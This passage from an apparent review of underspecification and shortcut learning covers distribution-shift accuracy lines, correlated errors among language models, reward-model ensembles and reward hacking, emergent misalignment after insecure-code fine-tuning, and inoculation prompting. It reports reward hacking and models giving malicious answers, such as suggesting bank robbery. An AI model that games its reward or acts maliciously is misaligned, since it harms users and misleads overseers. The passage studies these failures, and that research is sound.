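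Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why they do not. The inputs form two round clouds of points in *d* dimensions, one per class, and a linear classifier draws a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy depends only on *m*, the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's width, and the probit transform of the accuracy is exactly *m*. The shift multiplies the separation of the clouds by α and their width by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. The new value is then

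*m*′ = (α/γ) *m* + a term of order 1/√*d*

The last term is small because, as with the random-feature networks, a random shift in many dimensions barely affects any particular classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, every classifier with 95% in-distribution accuracy drops to about 87.5% under the shift, and every one with 80% drops to about 72%, whichever features it relies on.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. A shortcut that stops working has a similar effect without an adversary, because the inputs change along a cue that some models use and others ignore.

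Tissue slides are the clearest exception to the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models decide whether a small patch of a slide contains tumour, and the shifted test uses slides from a hospital missing from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. This scatter remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

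Some artificial corruptions also broke the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs independently at each pixel, R² was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. A developer looking at the pictures would have had no obvious way to tell which test to trust.

### Agreement between pairs of models

Miller and colleagues needed correct labels for the shifted data to see whether a line existed. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to check without those labels. They measured agreement between pairs of networks, which is the share of inputs to which both give the same answer. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

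| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Tissue slides | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

This gives a way to estimate accuracy under new conditions. A developer measures how often pairs of networks agree on the old data and on unlabelled new data, fits a line to those agreement rates, and uses it to predict a network's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the old data. For the fog photographs, the agreement line predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on the old data will score about 88.3%, while the line fitted to real accuracies gives 87.4%. On shifts where the linear relationships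 hold, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most two percentage points.

The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, accuracy often followed a line, but agreement followed a different one. Baek and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

A learner could measure agreement for itself, so the finding bears on the claim that a learner can notice ambiguity. On the tissue slides, scattered agreement would have warned a developer that the ordinary test score was unreliable for the new hospital before any doctor had labelled a slide from there. But the warning covers the whole dataset and does not identify the patches a doctor should label or the rival rules behind them. It also depends on the networks making different mistakes. If the shift led every network to the same wrong answers, agreement would stay high while accuracy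 fell, and the method would wrongly predict high accuracy.

### Better test scores with worse results elsewhere

An accidental cue that helps in-distribution and misleads elsewhere should sometimes make the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy slope downwards. In a large study of transfer learning, Florian Wenzel and others (2022) found rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines and scatter with no clear trend, but no falling line. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the way researchers choose models had hidden such cases.

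They returned to the tissue slides with ten networks that differed only in the pretraining seed. For each network, they retrained the last layer with ten seeds and saved the model after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. The retraining seed made little difference. With more passes, in-distribution accuracy tended to rise slightly while accuracy at the new hospital fell.

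The range of in-distribution scores was narrow, so the researchers also trained final layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for responding to the same directions in the input. These models covered a much wider range, which made the falling trend obvious and also revealed a rising one. This suggests that accuracy at the new hospital peaks and then declines as a model fits its training hospitals more closely.

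When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for the full ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared and they saw the same vertical line as the earlier study. Many benchmarks do something similar by selecting each method's best model on the in-distribution test, which leaves only what Teney and colleagues call "a thin vertical slice" of the graph. They cite a new benchmark on which Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues tuned every method to 98–99% in-distribution accuracy and reported no correlation in either direction. A correlation would have been very hard to detect with so little variation in in-distribution accuracy.

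Ordinary training without the diversity penalty also produced inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, contains pictures of water birds and land birds, usually against matching backgrounds. Teney and colleagues attribute these patterns to misspecification, which is the same as structural failure. They prove that inverse patterns can occur in a linear model, where adding an accidental feature lowers the in-distribution error but raises the error elsewhere if the feature changes enough. They do not claim to know how common such cases are.

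*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training examples, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on shifted data negative instead of positive. It also proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under these conditions.

Across models, accuracy on a whole shifted test set can rise with in-distribution accuracy even while accuracy on part of that set falls. Suppose a shifted test set is half ordinary pictures and half pictures in which a cue points to the wrong answer. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary half and 40% on the misleading half, and model B scores 92% and 34%. Model B is better overall, at 63% against 60%, but worse on the misleading half. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution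 Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a method called OODSelect to search widely used benchmarks for such groups of examples. They found coherent groups, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, in which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. A method built to search for such groups will tend to find some, so the evidence is the groups' size and the recognisable content their members share.

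Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and attribute the line to the choice of benchmarks. They argue that most popular benchmarks contain no shift in which an accidental cue becomes harmful, and therefore cannot test whether models rely on one. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* reports that benchmarks in which the cue reverses do not show a strong rising line. The line is good evidence that models with equal scores will perform similarly on new photographs of the same kinds of object, but these studies suggest it is poor evidence about what happens when a cue fails.

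### Equal scores within a broad trend

The line and the seed results can also both hold for the same shift, because they compare different sets of models. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, five designs, P to T, each have three training runs with different seeds. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on a shifted test.

| Design | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
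| P | 49.9% / 25% | 50.2% / 30% | 49.9% / 35% |
| Q | 59.9% / 35% | 60.2% / 40% | 59.9% / 45% |
| R | 69.9% / 45% | 70.2% / 50% | 69.9% / 55% |
| S | 79.9% / 55% | 80.2% / 60% | 79.9% / 65% |
| T | 89.9% / 65% | 90.2% / 70% | 89.9% / 75% |

Across all fifteen models, in-distribution accuracy accounts for 92% of the variation in shifted accuracy, a better fit than for the pretrained wildlife models. Within any one design, however, the correlation is exactly zero. A developer who has settled on design T and keeps the run with the best test score gets 70% shifted accuracy, when another run would have given 75% and a third 65%. The overall trend can help the developer choose T over P, but not choose among runs of T.

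If R² in the example were 0.995 over the same range of accuracies, the models could differ from the line by only about one percentage point on average. So for the new photographs and the fog, any hidden differences in overall accuracy between equally good models must be small. This agrees with the retraining results for ResNet-50, where the seed mattered little on ObjectNet but much more on pixelated images.

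Even subgroup scores meant to reveal shortcuts can fail to predict subgroup scores after a distribution shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in which the label distribution differs across data sources, as the rate of pneumonia did between the two hospitals. Over five seeds, a model's in-distribution worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) poorly predicted its worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor.

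### Shared mistakes among language models

Comparing the accuracy of two models does not show whether they make the same mistakes. This matters in practice for language models, because developers increasingly use one company's model to check another's. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) had already hinted that language models might be alike. It found that question-answering models pretrained on different collections of text fall on a single accuracy line, unlike image models with different pretraining, and suggests this may be because the text collections had much in common.

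*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added about two percentage points to the rate, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added about five.

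Random choice understates how often unrelated models would make the same error, because test writers include wrong answers that are meant to tempt. If two unrelated models, when wrong, each chose the same tempting option 60% of the time and the other two wrong options 20% each, they would give the same answer on 44% of the questions they both got wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would add to the effect, especially for better models, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error. Neither effect easily explains the whole gap.

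Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often merely by both being right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of its single choice.

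Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In a preliminary check, models with a different architecture did not seem different enough to change this result. The researchers used only multiple-choice questions and say that free-text answers need other measures.

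Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models tend to fail on the same inputs, but that stronger models were less similar to other models. Several samples from one strong model still failed together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who knew nothing about the questions and answered 50% to all of them would have perfectly correlated errors.

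Overlap between models' failures can also rise because each model fails more often. For each pair of 14 models, *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) divided the number of examples that both failed by the number that at least one failed. The average rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.49 on inputs with corrupted text, images and sound. Models that failed independently on 29% of clean inputs and 66% of corrupted ones would show the same rise.

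### What agreement would mean

Two models that agree may both have learned the intended rule or the same shortcut. On inputs like the training data, agreement and accuracy usually rise together, and when good models agree, they are usually right. Under new conditions, agreement does not guarantee accuracy. All six network designs in the planted-pixel experiment learned to follow the pixel, and Teney and colleagues point out that different architectures can share a simplicity bias.

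A learner that asks a person whenever its models disagree will ask fewer questions if the models share errors, but it will be wrong more often when it doesn't ask. For example, two models might each give the wrong answer on 10% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases and are both wrong on 1%. If half of each model's errors are shared, they disagree on 10% and are both wrong on 5%. The learner then asks a little more than half as many questions, which could be mistaken for progress, but makes five times as many mistakes without asking.

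## Language models and reward models trained on ambiguous data

Language models make overlapping mistakes, which suggests that their training gives them similar preferences among rules. Much of that preference comes from pretraining. A model pretrained on a huge body of human writing might resolve an ambiguity as a person would, because it has already learned the intended concept. But pretraining could also make an unintended rule easier to learn.

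A model can learn a shortcut even when it can represent the intended rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that can use all of their earlier reasoning with models that solve each subtask in a separate context. The full-context models can represent the rule that the separate-context models use, and the two perform about equally well in-distribution. But simplicity bias can lead the full-context models to a shortcut that relies on text outside the current subtask, which fails when that text changes. A KWIK learner needs the true rule to be in its hypothesis set, while ordinary training must also select that rule.

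*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on sequences following an abstract rule about the roles tokens play. The rule might be, for example, that the last token repeats the first. In some training sets, the researchers also tied particular tokens to particular roles, so that a model could succeed by either learning the rule or memorising the ties. They then tested the models on sequences with the ties reversed. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained without ties generalised well, but models trained with the strongest ties did not. With a larger vocabulary, models generalised well however strong the ties were. The larger vocabulary did not rule out memorising the ties, but it probably made them harder to learn than the abstract rule.

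### Reward models with equal scores

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a network, called a reward model, to score answers. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. They then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the language model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

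Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of two responses to one prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers the second is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference between scores affects this prediction, so a model that scores two replies 1 and 2 fits the data as well as one that scores them 101 and 102. This ambiguity is harmless when a developer uses one model to compare replies to one prompt, because both models give the same reply the higher score. It causes trouble when a developer combines several models, for example by taking the lowest of their scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore added a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero, then tested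 whether reward models still disagree in ways that matter.

A Google group that included D'Amour and Heller pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying the starting weights and the part of the text collection each run saw. They then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds on each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Held-out accuracy was nearly equal within each group, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. The largest models judged 71.4% of the Reddit comparisons correctly, give or take 0.8 points.

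A simple way to use a reward model is to sample several responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. The table shows the results of this method on the Reddit task with the largest reward models. The first three score columns give the average score of the chosen summary according to the model that chose it, other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy, and those fine-tuned from different pretrained copies. The last two columns give the share of cases in which two reward models chose the same summary.

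| Summaries sampled | Chooser's score | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

Any imperfect reward model overrates the summary it picks, because choosing the highest score out of 64 also selects for errors in that summary's favour. It is more informative to compare reward models that share the chooser's pretraining with those that don't. Picking the best of 64 summaries gains 2.21 points by the chooser's own score, 1.96 by models with the same pretraining, and only 1.68 by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappears when the scoring model has different pretraining. For the smallest models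 the corresponding loss is about a fifth, so larger reward models did not remove the problem.

Disagreement between reward models grew when Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They repeatedly sampled summaries from the language model during training and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. The rank correlation fell as training went on, and it fell most between reward models with different pretraining and when the language model had more freedom to change. This is underspecification, but unlike in the camera and seed experiments, training itself shifts the conditions by moving the outputs away from the examples that people rated.

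### Ensembles that share a mistake

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, either from five pretrained copies or by fine-tuning one copy five times. They trained language models against the average score of each ensemble and judged the results with a larger reward model. A penalty in the training objective limits how far the language model moves from its starting behaviour, so lowering it allows more optimisation. The table gives the larger model's average score on the assistant task for the smallest reward models.

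| Penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three methods perform almost the same. As the penalty falls, the language model trained against a single reward model first improves and then becomes much worse. Ensembles delay this decline, and varying the pretraining helps far more than varying only the fine-tuning. But even the ensemble with five pretraining seeds declines at the lowest penalty. Larger reward models do better, and ensembles of them with different pretraining seeds show no decline by this measure.

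The judge's scores may be too high, because it was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data. Both judges, which are models rather than people, rated ensembles above single models, but PaLM 2's ratings revealed more reward hacking.

The researchers then looked for mistakes that every member of an ensemble shared. On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half after training. On the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long and copied longer stretches of the original post. Language models trained to be factual wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for factual errors.

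These failures have different causes. In the preference data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so length was somewhat informative, and training exaggerated its importance. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so their frequency alone does not explain why the reward models favoured them. The models' shared preference for lists may have come from other features that accompany lists, or from the models' inductive bias. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

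The arithmetic of averages explains why more members may not help. Suppose that each model's error has variance *s*² and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of an average of *m* models then has variance

*s*² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*)

If reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five models leaves 44% of the original error variance. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging any number of models leaves at least 60%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about judges with related training, where more judges add little information. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in the learned reward transfer to the true reward when the two are close enough, and uses this to explain why averaging reduces reward hacking. Averaging can bring the learned reward closer to the true reward only by cancelling errors that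 differ between models.

Later experiments have found both problems again. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data from one foundation model. On each of four test sets, their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, so a score was typically about two points from the mean. Constant offsets between the models did not explain this variance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the judges' reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed despite the wrong answers.

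Labelling the known exploits did not fix the reward model either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) paired responses that exploited a reward model with preferred responses to the same prompts, and trained a new reward model using these pairs. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set, and a language model trained against it still learned to exploit it, mostly in new ways. KWIK learning suits small sets of hypotheses, but here there seem to be too many wrong rules to rule out quickly.

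A learner could also use disagreement among reward models to choose which comparisons to ask people about. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that Gleave and Irving tried this in 2022 and found that it did no better than choosing comparisons at random. They suspected this was because their models all came from the same pretrained model. The result is evidence against one low-compute way of detecting ambiguity. Ensembles with varied pretraining are a better candidate, but they can also miss mistakes, as their shared preference for lists shows.

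### Insecure code and a broad rule

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples from one area, and people then use it in many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, "act maliciously". Both rules produce insecure code on held-out programming requests, so an in-distribution test cannot show which one the model learned.

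Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight more subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject they generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set with three seeds. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice on any of these subjects produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

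In a second control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same but had the request give an educational reason for wanting it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 35.8% of cases after training on the ordinary version and 0.6% after training on the educational one. Another company's model wrote the code in both versions. When the model being trained had written the insecure code itself, the rate for the ordinary version was 26.2%. The flaws in the code therefore do not produce the broad behaviour by themselves, and what they imply about the writer's motive seems to matter.

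The effect varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found increases of 13.4 percentage points on its own alignment test and 23.1 on a test of deception. It then fine-tuned models from four other families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds per model, and called the effect consistent only if both seeds showed it. Models that started out better aligned lost more (a correlation of −0.60), which is partly to be expected because a model with a high initial score has further to fall. These experiments cover much larger models than the seed studies of pretraining, but two seeds per model give a very rough picture of the variation.

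Emergent misalignment differs from the tank example because the model's earlier training conflicted with one of the two rules. The insecure code fits both the narrow and the broad rule, but GPT-4o had already been taught to give harmless answers to general questions. Some of the effect could therefore be the model forgetting that training. Experiments by Wang and colleagues on a version of GPT-4o without safety training suggest that forgetting is not the whole explanation. That version did not generally tend to give malicious answers before fine-tuning, but it did after fine-tuning on wrong advice.

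### Why models learn the broad rule

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased, tested the top thousand, and kept ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

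On this account, pretraining makes the broad rule easy to learn because the model has already learned from its text how a malicious character talks, so fine-tuning needs only to strengthen that character. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a complete example, which suggests that the broad rule takes little information to specify. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for their likely origin. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

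If a narrow solution were about as easy to reach, different training runs should sometimes find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model without a higher training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as the researchers evaluated more answers. They cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others, which found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. Stable results do not show that the data determined the rule, as with the passive sentences in HANS.

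The pretrained model also partly predicts which questions will elicit the misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared each question's harmlessness score before any instruction training with its score after the harmful fine-tuning, and found correlations averaging 0.30 on their two large question sets. A model's internal response to a question before the harmful fine-tuning accounted for 20–50% of the variation in later scores. The rest presumably depends on the fine-tuning data and on noise.

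A single villainous persona may be too simple an explanation of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) kept the content of several fine-tuning sets and changed only the format of the prompts, for example by putting requests for advice in another style. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Misalignment directions, which summarise the internal change that fine-tuning causes, had low and sometimes negative similarity between models trained on differently formatted data. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model they examined. Both results could hold, because models that share an active feature can differ in many other ways. But the rule the models learn seems to involve the form of the request as well as the motive behind the answer.

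### A sentence that changes the rule

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns by adding a sentence to its training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* with school mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these examples used both Spanish and capitals, even for unrelated requests. The researchers then put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test. This model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the added sentence mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

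The examples are still logically ambiguous after the extra sentence is added. Every modified example contains the sentence, so the examples fit both "always speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to", and none shows what to do when the sentence is missing. The sentence introduces the second rule as an alternative, and fine-tuning favours it. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes a Spanish answer less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

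The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code and for two other datasets. When tested without that sentence, all three fine-tuned models gave far fewer misaligned answers than ordinary fine-tuned models but kept the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. This is the most direct support for the claim that several rules fit the data. If the inoculated model fits the original examples about as closely as the ordinary fine-tuned model does, both belong to the near-optimal set. Ordinary training consistently produced the broadly misaligned model, and Zhang and colleagues could not get the narrow one by changing the learning schedule.

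The third dataset contains only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it still caused some misalignment. This complicates the idea that the broad rule is just "be evil". Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such answers as a sign of bad intent. Another possible rule is "give answers that most people would reject", which would cover both the odd tastes and the malicious replies.

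Wichers, Ebtekar and others developed the same method independently, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in four settings. In two of them, every training response shows the unwanted behaviour: code that passes only the visible test, and toxic replies to forum posts. Those data are wrong rather than ambiguous. The other two plant a second reading:

- *Restaurant reviews.* The model predicts a rating from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mention ambiance always have a rating of 3 or 4 and the others always have 0 to 2, and in the test the pattern reverses. An instruction to rate ambiance reviews more highly, used only in training, recovered most of the accuracy that the planted cue had cost.
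- *Arithmetic with a confident user.* The user proposes an answer and is always right in training, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says" both fit. Telling the model during training that the user is correct made it less likely to endorse wrong answers later, usually at a small cost in accuracy on the same task.

The wording of the prompt matters. A sentence that names the wrong cue, such as food instead of ambiance, does much worse. On the arithmetic task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the sentence that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. In four of five cases, the strength of this effect correlated with the sentence's success, at 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed for a base model that did not follow instructions.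 *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which looks for a better method than written prompts, reports that such sentences often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. The paper tried ten versions of one instruction and kept the best, which cast the model as a villainous adviser.

A sentence can therefore partly replace labelled examples. In CoinRun, researchers had to move the coin in some of the levels, whereas here the responses are unchanged. The sentence works because the model already learned the concept it refers to during pretraining. Tan and colleagues checked this by first training a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob". That phrase then inoculated the model against Spanish, although a matching phrase for capital letters, "You are Alice", was less effective.

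The rule that replaces the broad one may still be wrong in some contexts. Tan and colleagues found that some test-time instructions, including one about writing secure code, could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. Training on the educational insecure-code data had a similar effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, the model with a 0.6% rate on ordinary questions gave misaligned answers 7.3% of the time when the prompt recalled the educational setting, and 25.2% of the time on a question about ruling the world. When the model being trained had written the educational examples itself, the rate under the same reminder was 0.05%. Both models would have passed a standard evaluation, although they had learned different rules.

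Developers can resolve ambiguity in words only to the extent that they know what is ambiguous. A general warning about malice worked on three datasets, so the developer need not foresee each harmful answer, but someone still has to suspect that the model might learn malice rather than flattery or a preference for lists. In each of these experiments, the person who chose the sentence already knew which unwanted rule the model tended to learn.

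## Methods that train several disagreeing models

Inoculation prompting helps when a developer already suspects which unwanted rule a model will learn. Diverse-hypothesis training is a family of methods for finding rival rules without that knowledge. The developer trains several models that all fit the same labelled data, adds a term to the training loss that pushes them to predict differently on other inputs, and then uses a little extra information to choose one. Retraining with new seeds produces models that learn different rules only by chance, and often fails to do so when one cue is very easy to learn.

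The near-optimal set of a neural network is too large to list, so these methods need a rule for which differences between models count. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compares models only by their answers on target data, which are unlabelled examples from the conditions in which the model will be used. Two models that give the same answers on all of these examples count as one. This partly answers Soares's worry about a system that asks about wind patterns before it asks anything useful, because a rule that depends on the wind counts as a separate rule only if it changes the answer to some target example.

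### One network with several heads

Lee and colleagues illustrate their method, DivDis, with a classifier of cows and camels. In the labelled photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground both fit perfectly. The unlabelled photographs also include cows on sand and camels on grass.

DivDis trains a single network with several output heads. The heads share every layer except the last, and each head has its own last layer, which turns the shared features into an answer. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

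- *Fit.* This is the usual classification loss on the labelled data, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a head gives to the correct label.
- *Independence.* For each pair of heads, this is the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled data, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If *a* and *b* are the two answers, it equals *I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ], summed over all pairs of answers.
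- *Balance.* This compares how often a head gives each answer on the unlabelled data, *p*(*a*), with the share *q*(*a*) that the developer expects. It equals Σ *p*(*a*) ln [ *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) ], which is zero when the two match.

The whole objective is

Σᵢ Fit(*i*) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*i*, *j*) + λ₂ Σᵢ Balance(*i*)

where *i* and *j* run over the heads and the developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. A training step costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch of labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled ones.

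### Four photographs

Suppose the unlabelled data are four photographs, one for each combination of animal and ground, and one head has learned to recognise the animal. The table shows four possibilities for the other head, and its last two columns compare each one with the animal head.

| Other head | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Disagreements | Mutual information |
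|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal again | cow | cow | camel | camel | 0 | 0.69 |
| Animal, names swapped | camel | camel | cow | cow | 4 | 0.69 |
| Background | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 | 0 |
| Always "cow" | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 | 0 |

For the animal head and the background head, each of the four pairs of predictions occurs once, so *p*(*a*, *b*) is 1/4. Each head predicts "cow" half the time, so *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*) is also 1/4. Every logarithm is ln 1 = 0, so the mutual information is 0, which means that one head's prediction gives no information about the other's.

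Two identical heads produce only two pairs of answers, each half the time, so their mutual information is 2 × ½ ln(½ / ¼) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Two exactly opposite heads also produce only two pairs, so they have the same mutual information. The head with the names swapped disagrees with the animal head on every photograph but relies on the same feature. A loss that rewarded only disagreement would be lowest for this pair, so Lee and colleagues train the heads to be independent.

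The last row shows why the objective includes the balance term. A head that always answers "cow" is independent of every other head, but it is useless. If the developer expects half of the photographs to show cows, the balance term adds ln 2 to the objective for that head and nothing for the animal and background heads.

The head with the names swapped and the head that always answers "cow" both contradict the labelled data on some of these photographs, so the fit term would normally rule them out. Training can still produce such behaviour on the unlabelled photographs if the network can tell them from the labelled ones, for example because they came from another camera. A head could then answer correctly on the labelled photographs and arbitrarily on the unlabelled ones.

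### Choosing a head

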